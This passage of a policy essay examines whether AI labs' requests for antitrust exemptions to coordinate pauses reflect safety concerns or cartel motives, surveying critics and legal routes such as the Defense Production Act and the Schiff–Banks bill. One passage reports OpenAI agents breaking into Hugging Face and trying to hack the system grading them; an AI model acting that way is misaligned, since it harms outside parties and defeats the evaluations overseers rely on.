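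Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Anthropic mainly wants cartel profits. If a company with sincere fears is three times as likely to accept such a delay as one seeking cartel profits, that chance should fall to 12.5 percent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the chance should fall to about 26 percent. The lower ratio would be reasonable for someone who sees the delay as a way to win support for a law that binds everybody while giving up little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) does present the voluntary steps as a demonstration of belief in the legislation Amodei proposes. A ratio between the two seems fair until the delay is over.

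Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could measure what it gave up each time. He also admits that although Anthropic can more easily pull other companies toward safer practices when it leads, its leading speeds up the field.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Including a private placement, the company and its selling shareholders raised about $119.5 billion. We would expect such a sale whether Anthropic wants to make AI safer or to dominate the market, because a lab needs money to stay at the frontier in either case.

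Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence for either side. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so this is weak evidence of fear. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

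That fits poorly with Amodei's request for legal speed limits on full recursive self-improvement. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way whichever motive it had.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it unusual freedom to put safety before profit. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and a trust with no financial stake that can choose most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop a pause, whether it lost the company money or made it money.

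Google, Microsoft and five makers of chips or memory bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic and now owns more of it, so when a customer leaves Google for Claude, Google gets a little of the money back. That slightly weakens its reason to compete and would make a pause easier to keep, even without any plan to collude. The chipmakers have a reason to oppose a pause, because labs that slowed down might order fewer chips.

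### Cooperation against copying

The leading labs already share information in a way that affects their challengers. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

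A cartel would want this cooperation because copying helps cheaper rivals keep up. Labs worried about safety would also want it, since a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Ordinary companies with neither motive would want it too, just as competing shops warn each other about shoplifters. The cooperation would start to support the cartel explanation if the labs also agreed to refuse service to challengers that paid and followed the terms.

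If distillation is part of the reason Moonshot is only three months behind, stopping it would lengthen the leaders' lead and let them slow down for longer before anyone caught up. That would make a pause safer and also more profitable.

Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss this cooperation directly later that month. He said his division monitored such matters and wanted to make sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was also open to "creative solutions" to new problems, provided the division could still act against unlawful collaboration. He and Baasch both spoke months before Amodei asked for a waiver, and the labs' work against copying did not require any of them to hold back a product. Their remarks leave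 room for safety cooperation, but neither man endorsed an agreement to slow down.

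## Critics' charges and the replies to them

Federal officials sounded warier after Amodei asked for a waiver. On 15 September 2026, three days after his essay appeared, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

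Critics who suspect that pause agreements could be a cover for collusion often disagree with one another, so a good reply to one charge can fail to answer the others. Some think the companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that suit them, while others believe in the danger but don't trust the companies to police it. Another group argues that even sincere companies would abuse an antitrust exemption. Many critics also want a law instead of a private agreement.

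### Whether the companies exaggerate the danger

This charge predates the request for a waiver. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI start-ups, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The bootleggers, in his account, were the chief executives who would profit if regulation created a government-approved cartel of AI vendors. He also considered the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that a program is not alive and has no wants.

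That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He also thought it was premature to debate extinction when nobody could design a system that learned as well as a cat.

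In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving that post, in an online argument that Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that those rules then eliminate start-ups and open models.

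Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, citing the exemptions for firms with low revenue or cheap training runs. In 2025 he had also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Neither reply fully answers Sacks. Like California's thresholds, the exemptions do not spare Anthropic's most serious challengers, and a lab can welcome start-ups as customers without wanting any to train competing models.

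Scientists who earn nothing from the leading labs give a better reply. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Hinton is not completely disinterested, since he had invested in Cohere, a smaller developer. But later that year he, Bengio and more than 20 colleagues, most of them academics, asked the major companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They are unlikely to have asked for this as a favour to the companies.

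Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, some respondents work for AI companies, and nobody can check such a forecast. Still, the survey makes it implausible that a few chief executives invented the fear.

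In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei agrees with the 2023 critics that a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

A critic could reply that he rejected a pause when Anthropic was behind and proposed one when it was ahead. But the 2023 open letter asked labs to stop training only systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. Anthropic's first model was weaker than GPT-4, so that pause would have let the company catch up, yet it did not sign the letter. This is modest evidence against the theory that Anthropic talks about danger whenever doing so benefits it, though a small company hoping to overtake OpenAI might have disliked any pause.

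The break-in at Hugging Face has also weakened Andreessen's argument. OpenAI's agents did not have to be alive, or want anything in the human sense, to attack Hugging Face or to try to hack the system that graded them. But the economic damage was minimal, and Amodei's fear that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage remains a forecast. It is much harder to argue now than in 2023 that there is no danger, but the evidence doesn't show how long a pause would need to be.

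### Warnings from people with something to gain

Defenders of the companies often reply that a person's motive for making a claim does not settle whether it is true. Someone who sells fire extinguishers may be right that a kitchen is on fire, and others can check.

The critics have financial interests too. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun accused its competitors. If such an interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute most of the accusations as well as most of the warnings.

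A developer's motive still matters when outsiders can't check its claims. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would warn the public 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous, but also 60 percent of the time if it were safe, because a slowdown would be profitable. After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous rises only to 27 percent. It would rise to 69 percent if the warning came from an outside evaluator that also caught 90 percent of dangerous models but raised false alarms about only 10 percent of safe ones.

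A developer's warning about AI is weak evidence of danger if the developer would profit from it, but the profit motive does not show that the danger is fake. This is a practical reason to want independent tests of both warnings and reassurances, since a developer that wants to release a model quickly has a motive to say that it is safe.

### Whether the companies can police themselves

Other critics agree that the danger is real but reject the people offering to manage it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions outweigh his fear, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

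Karpf's most specific complaint is about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluator earned as much as Anthropic's staff, and the money came from people invested in Anthropic, the job would depend on the company's goodwill. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

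He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, a non-profit Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also dismissed the White House accord. Five days after the companies signed it, she called big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

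Amodei concedes more of this than his critics sometimes acknowledge, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes embedded evaluators in its outline for legislation. A law would address the complaint that Anthropic can withdraw its permission, but evaluators could still hope for a better-paid job at the company they were inspecting. Government backing does not guarantee success either, since federal examiners worked inside the largest US banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

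Distrust of the companies is also a poor reason to leave them racing, because a company that can't be trusted to hold back probably can't be trusted to build quickly and carefully either. Karpf himself calls the present race for market share a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer believes competition in AI reduces risk. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model leaking their data, because they can switch to another developer, but less plausible for dangers that fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

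### How sincere companies could still abuse an exemption

Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so they could collaborate. Huamani reports that he argued they could collude and stifle competition. His argument does not depend on the danger being fake or on anyone lying. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, likewise sets aside Amodei's motives. It compares his safety proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

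The article first criticizes Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent tests. Even an honestly designed test could burden open-weight developers more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters on its own servers and try again. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. Those risks are real, but a rule that addresses them would still help companies that keep their models closed.

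The principle that motive does not settle truth cannot justify the particular terms of a pause. Suppose everyone accepts that frontier models are dangerous, and the labs propose a pause. It could end after three months unless an independent body renews it, or it could last until the labs vote to end it. Both versions reduce the danger equally for the first three months, and Hinton's warnings support both equally. Only the second version lets the labs prolong the pause because it is profitable. To defend it, they would have to explain why safety requires that they decide when the pause ends, and even a completely sincere company might be unable to do so.

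Even if an exemption invites abuse, that doesn't settle the matter in Hawley's favor. Suppose a joint slowdown would benefit the public by 100 units and abuse of the exemption would harm it by 150 units. Granting the exemption is still worthwhile if the chance of abuse is below two thirds. Someone who would refuse it in all circumstances must believe that abuse is close to certain, that the slowdown is worth little, or that the same benefit is available without an exemption.

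Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law relies on that last possibility, though he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that Altman also distinguished pacing from stopping. OpenAI had already shown that a company can stop some work by itself. Kahn notes that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and that some of its largest runs were still on hold in August.

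Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, supports part of Altman's argument. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a joint slowdown carries much more legal risk than joint safety work. Altman's statement also creates legal risk. Stan reports that the subscribers' complaint puts Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver beside Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

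In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The accusation has some force if the companies say they need the exemption merely to discuss safety, because existing law already allows much of that. But if they want to slow down together, they have a real legal problem and an honest reason to ask. The companies should say which they want, since Amodei's narrow waiver would cover only the talks, while the broad exemption that Law360 describes would also cover a slowdown.

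Some senators disagree with Hawley. Gold reports that the senators who wanted an exemption in the annual defence bill had secured a narrow one earlier in 2026.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. A cartel would like both, but so might a frightened company that wants the agreement as a stopgap until a law covers the companies that refuse to sign. The agreement would be unnecessary once a law set the pace, so a request for an exemption that ends when the law takes effect would fit the stopgap explanation, while a request for a permanent one would support Ferguson's suspicion.

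The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", but Trump himself gave a reason to doubt that they want only protection from competitors. In September he asked why industry leaders would call for regulation that could, if strongly implemented, drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies seeking only protection would be unlikely to request rules that could bankrupt them. They may expect milder rules than Trump does, however, so whether the charge is fair depends on what the rules would contain.

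### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts said

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers on 17 November. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. It offered two positions:

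1. No exemption is needed, because existing law can already tell narrow safety cooperation from a plain restraint on competition.
2. An exemption or guidance is needed, because such agreements are legally risky whatever their motive, and a defined safe harbour would help.

Most respondents opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would still be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or the FTC's similar advisory opinions. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could coordinate a pause under existing law. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a "slippery slope" without it.

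The experts agreed more on their conclusions than on their reasons. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another answered that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against a loss of competition, and that allowing them to do so would invite companies to invoke every other social goal. That expert preferred guidance to a statute partly because agencies can easily change or withdraw it. A lab planning a year-long pause might see that as a defect, since a new administration could withdraw the lab's protection halfway through.

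The Chamber chose the contributors and describes them as leading antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, but it published their answers without names and didn't say how many took each position. "Most" could therefore mean six out of ten or nineteen out of twenty, and readers can't check whether any of the experts have worked for a frontier developer or one of its challengers. The Chamber's own interest is also unclear, because its members include many businesses that buy AI.

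Counting votes for the two positions would not have helped much, because the second combines an exemption with guidance. One expert who opposed an exemption but wanted guidance felt closer to the first position, while another with nearly the same view voted for the second. The phrase "safety cooperation" is also so broad that an expert may think existing law can handle joint testing but not a joint halt to training.

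The panel is useful evidence of how some antitrust specialists view exemptions, and it suggests that opposition to an exemption extends beyond critics of the technology industry. It can't show what most antitrust experts think or how a court would rule. Antitrust expertise also doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the panel can't show whether a slowdown's benefits would outweigh its harms.

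### A law instead of an agreement

One of the Chamber's experts argued that the debate should focus on making frontier AI safe, and that regulation in advance was the policy that would do so. Khan has called on Congress to help regulate AI. Karpf, citing Khan, adds that the FTC could do more with its existing powers and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

On this point Amodei mostly agrees with his critics. In June, before he asked for a waiver, he called for binding federal rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His November outline had five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. They still disagree about who writes the rules and what the companies may do together before those rules exist.

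Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance, and they did. Carney calls the result "regulatory robbery". If he is right that big business created the rules, moving the agreement into a statute would help little. But a company's support for a bill doesn't prove that it wrote the terms, and Congress can adopt compulsory testing while rejecting the company's thresholds. A bill is also public, so challengers can object to a clause that would hurt them.

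Sacks opposes public rules as well. He says a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and would leave models waiting for approval while China raced ahead. The worry about delay is reasonable. If an agency needed 60 days to test a model and could test two at a time, and six developers submitted models on the same day, the last two would wait 180 days. An established lab could keep selling its older models during that time, while a newcomer might have nothing to sell. More testers would shorten the wait, so this is a better argument for funding the agency properly than against testing.

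Kahn replies to Sacks with a joke by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although Kahn admits that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. It is less reassuring for an industry with around five frontier labs, where losing one would matter much more than losing one restaurant. It also doesn't support a private pause, because health rules don't permit restaurants to agree on how many meals to serve.

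Kahn also points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That counters the claim that China doesn't regulate AI, but labelling rules do little to slow the training of frontier models. Sacks's concern about falling behind applies to any slowdown that leaves China out, whether Congress or the companies arrange it.

Hawley's record shows that a person can oppose an exemption and still support limits on AI. In September 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit those systems for federal testing. Companies could obey such a law without agreeing on anything with their rivals.

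But a law takes time and might come too late to prevent the dangerous swarm that Amodei fears. In June he had compared America's political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Critics who reject both an exemption and a private agreement have to say what should happen while Congress deliberates. Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse, but they do propose a structure for safety talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

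## Legal limits on an exemption

Governments could permit joint safety work among AI labs in several ways without giving them a general antitrust exemption. Some of these ways would be much easier than others to use as cover for a cartel. The risk depends largely on whether the permission covers an agreed slowdown or only shared information, who must approve the plan, who sits in on the meetings, what the public can read, who can still sue, and when the protection ends.

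### Advice from the antitrust agencies

Labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department usually replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it might sue if the labs went ahead. It normally publishes both the request and the reply.

A favourable letter is hard to abuse because it gives labs little protection. It covers only the plan they described, the department can change its mind, and states and customers can still sue. If four labs got a letter for joint testing and then agreed to delay their models, the letter would not cover the delay. A letter could in principle cover a slowdown, but the department would have to announce that it did not object to something that looks like an output limit.

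Letters can also be slow. Schnabel and Crane, who support a new exemption, object in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the process often takes months, while researchers who find a flaw in several companies' models may need to act immediately. The agencies can choose to move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related public health requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel asked for "prompt (!)" replies about AI, and another wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

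The agencies can also publish general guidelines. They issued a set on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024. As Felstead explains, the guidelines contained "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three comparable research efforts remained independent. With five frontier labs, two could do research together and leave three independent, but a pause that all five joined would leave none.

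Felstead doubts that such zones would help frontier labs. He suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research, or at least a promise to judge it under the rule of reason. The agencies have since asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But Godoy reports that Ferguson has said President Trump will set the government's AI policy, so the White House may decide what any new guidelines say about AI.

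### Notice in return for smaller penalties

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, protects joint research without requiring approval. Courts must judge qualifying research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing also owe only actual damages, instead of treble damages, if they later lose an antitrust lawsuit. The government publishes the participants' names and the general purpose of their work. No official has to attend their meetings, and the protection does not expire.

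Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover labs that design safety tests together. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of the participants' products, so it may not cover a pause. He proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when they are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and it could start only in response to a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

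That amendment might not be enough to save a pause in court. The Act requires judges to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and after the engineers' case, a lower risk to the public probably doesn't count as such a factor. Labs could therefore gain the right to be judged under the rule of reason and still lose. To prevent that, Congress would also have to instruct judges to consider safety.

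The smaller penalty could also make abuse profitable. In the earlier example, a slowdown cost 100 million subscribers $12 each and gave the labs the whole $1.2 billion. If the labs had a 50 percent chance of losing a lawsuit, treble damages would cost them an expected $1.8 billion, more than they gained. Actual damages would cost them an expected $0.6 billion, half their gain. Reduced damages make sense for joint research that rarely harms customers, but not for an agreement that could be very profitable because it harms them.

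### Agreements that officials supervise

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind FEMA's pandemic agreement, imposes much stricter rules:

1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials announce each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs it, representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and someone makes a verbatim transcript.
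3. The responsible official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose, and publish that finding.
4. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor how the companies carry out the agreement.
5. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

Customers and states can still sue, but companies have a defence if they kept to the approved plan and officials actively supervised it. A company loses that defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

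These rules would make it hard to turn a safety meeting into a discussion of prices. They would work less well in closed meetings, and officials can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, both of which would come up constantly in talks about frontier models. The process can also be slow, as it was for FEMA.

It is also unclear whether the Act could cover a pause. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a President could argue that it covers defending against the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears. But governments have mostly used these agreements to increase supplies of goods such as masks or fuel, and no court appears to have decided whether companies could use one to produce less.

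### The European test

A US exemption would not protect labs from European law, which applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and expressly mentions those that limit production or technical development. Its third paragraph allows an exception if the companies prove all of the following:

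- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, although the European Commission may give informal guidance on new questions. Companies do not need to publish anything, and the Commission, national authorities and customers can challenge them later.

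In 1999 the Commission used the exception to allow washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines, and buyers would also save on electricity. An agreement to withhold AI models that fail a safety test would be somewhat similar, but a cap on every lab's progress would not, because it would hold back the best products along with the worst.

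Labs would also have to show that their own customers benefit enough to offset their losses. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some benefits to society in environmental and similar cases, but count only the part that reaches consumers in the affected market. In the earlier example, users lost 60 per period from a slowdown that prevented an expected harm of 100. If users would have suffered half of that harm, they would gain 50 and lose 60, so the slowdown would fail the test even though the public as a whole was better off. If their share were 70 percent, the slowdown could pass.

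### A law that sets the pace

A binding statute would impose a pause without a private agreement for antitrust enforcers to police. For example, Congress could require every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. The requirement would also bind labs that would never have signed a pause agreement.

Antitrust enforcers would still have to make sure that the labs did not agree to do only what the law required, as the German carmakers had.

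| Route | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? | Who approves the plan? | What can the public read? | Who can still sue? | When does protection end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | In principle | Justice Department, without binding itself | The request and reply | Everyone | When the department changes its mind |
| New guidelines | Depends on the wording | Nobody | The guidelines | Everyone | When the agencies withdraw them |
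| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not | Nobody | Names and general purpose | Everyone, usually for actual damages only | No set date |
| Defense Production Act | Untested | A senior official, after the Attorney General's finding | The finding and any records officials don't withhold | Everyone, but companies have a defence | After five years, unless renewed |
| Article 101(3) | Yes, under strict conditions | Nobody in advance | Nothing automatically | Authorities and customers | When the conditions no longer hold |
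| Binding statute | No agreement needed | Congress | The law | Nobody, under antitrust law, for mere obedience | When Congress chooses |

Of the existing US routes to an antitrust exemption, only the Defense Production Act requires officials to attend the meetings where companies draft an agreement. It therefore offers the best protection against a disguised cartel, if it can cover a pause at all. Joint testing and incident reports don't withhold any product, so the burden of supervising them this closely would probably outweigh the benefit.

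### What the 2026 bill would allow

On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the House version. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version. The bill does not appear to have become law.

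Senators Banks and Schiff presented their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defences, and does not mention an agreed slowdown. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a one-page summary, lists only sharing information and assistance as things companies could do.

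The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), could permit more than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei later requested. It would let companies agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, development or release of AI, provided that their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include theft by a hostile country, help with building biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of human control. They also include AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to those harms, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for pacing.

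Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies. The companies would not have to wait for approval, and no official would have to attend their meetings. The bill sets no end date for the exemption or for any delay.

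The bill contains serious safeguards. A company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what it did had another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement, but would have to show that it was likely to increase the security risks overall. Schnabel and Crane think these protections would make abuse highly unlikely.

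It is too optimistic to expect legal limits on an exemption to prevent collusion through agreed delays. The main safeguard depends on motive, which the agreement itself would not reveal. Customers and challengers would also have to find out about a delay before they could sue over it. If four labs secretly agreed to hold back their next models for three months, outsiders might notice only that progress had slowed, which could have many causes.

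The bill's express ban on price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to information sharing, though Banks' press release presents the ban without that limit. The limit matters little for price fixing, because an agreement on prices is not an agreement to delay AI. But an agreement to delay AI could divide a market. For example, one lab could delay its product for businesses while another delayed its product for consumers. Each would face less competition in the other market, and the express ban would not apply. The labs would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. Congress could easily extend the ban to cover agreements to delay AI.

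Supporters of the bill include Google and Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025 and now works with American Compass, a conservative think tank. She called the exemption "well crafted" to limit the risk to competition. Her statement concerns information sharing and defences against foreign adversaries, so it gives little support to an exemption for joint delays.

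Banks and Schiff, whose photographs accompany Gold's report, were apparently the senators who had earlier secured an exemption in the annual defence bill. Her September headline said they had "sought" it, which suggests that later negotiations may have removed it from the bill. If its terms matched those of the July bill, it would also have covered agreements to slow AI development.

### Felstead, Hanley and Rao, and Amodei

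Besides his amendment for pauses, Felstead supports an exemption that would let labs share information about AI risks but not agree to slow down. He would model it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks and help one another respond.

Hanley and Rao's structure for safety talks involves no exemption, so customers could still sue if the talks turned into an agreement to hold back products. The threat of lawsuits would discourage abuse, but the labs would still have no legally safe way to agree on a slowdown.

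Amodei's November outline for legislation addresses slowing AI development directly, through speed limits on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. Its need for an antitrust exemption would depend on who sets the pace. If the law set a waiting period, labs would only have to obey it. If the law required labs to negotiate the pace among themselves, they would need antitrust protection, and someone would have to supervise the negotiations.

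| Proposal | Information sharing | Agreed slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff–Banks bill | Yes | Yes, after secret notice to the Justice Department |
| Felstead's amendment to the research law | The existing law already covers much of it | Yes, after specific safety triggers |
| Felstead's exemption modelled on the cybersecurity law | Yes | No |
| Hanley and Rao's structure | Safety talks, without an exemption | No |
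| Amodei's November principles | Not their main purpose | By law, though the role of private agreements is unclear |

### Whether antitrust law deters useful cooperation

An exemption would be useful only if antitrust law deters some agreements that should be legal. Miller and several of the Chamber's experts think existing law leaves room for joint safety work. One expert accepted that legal uncertainty might discourage some useful cooperation, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions".

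Legal uncertainty can stop cooperation that is almost certainly legal. Suppose researchers at two labs want to discuss a flaw that affects both companies' models. The conversation would be worth $1 million to each lab and $50 million to the public. If there were a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that cost each lab $300 million, each lab's lawyer would weigh an expected cost of $3 million against the $1 million benefit and advise against the conversation. The public would then lose the $50 million benefit, even though the labs would probably have won the lawsuit.

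The best evidence that this happens is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. Schnabel and Crane quote him as saying that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. They also report that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers in off-the-record meetings. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

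Cybersecurity had a similar problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC reported that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane argue that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal but made the law much clearer. They give no figures for how much it increased information sharing.

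Most of this evidence comes from interested parties. The leading labs founded the Forum, and Schnabel and Crane's institute advised the bill's sponsors. Labs also have reasons besides antitrust law not to cooperate, including commercial rivalries, which Schnabel and Crane acknowledge. SpaceXAI has not joined the Forum, but several of its rivals have, so antitrust law can't be the main reason.

Some of the legal caution may be useful, because labs that agreed to cut off accounts they suspected of distillation might also shut out an honest challenger. A lawyer who insists on careful rules before such an agreement serves the purpose of antitrust law.

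There is much less evidence that antitrust law has prevented a worthwhile slowdown. Schnabel and Crane offer hypothetical cases instead. In one, companies want to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary pre-release access that an executive order requests, but each fears falling behind if it does so alone. The government could solve that problem without any agreement among the companies by asking each of them for 90 days.

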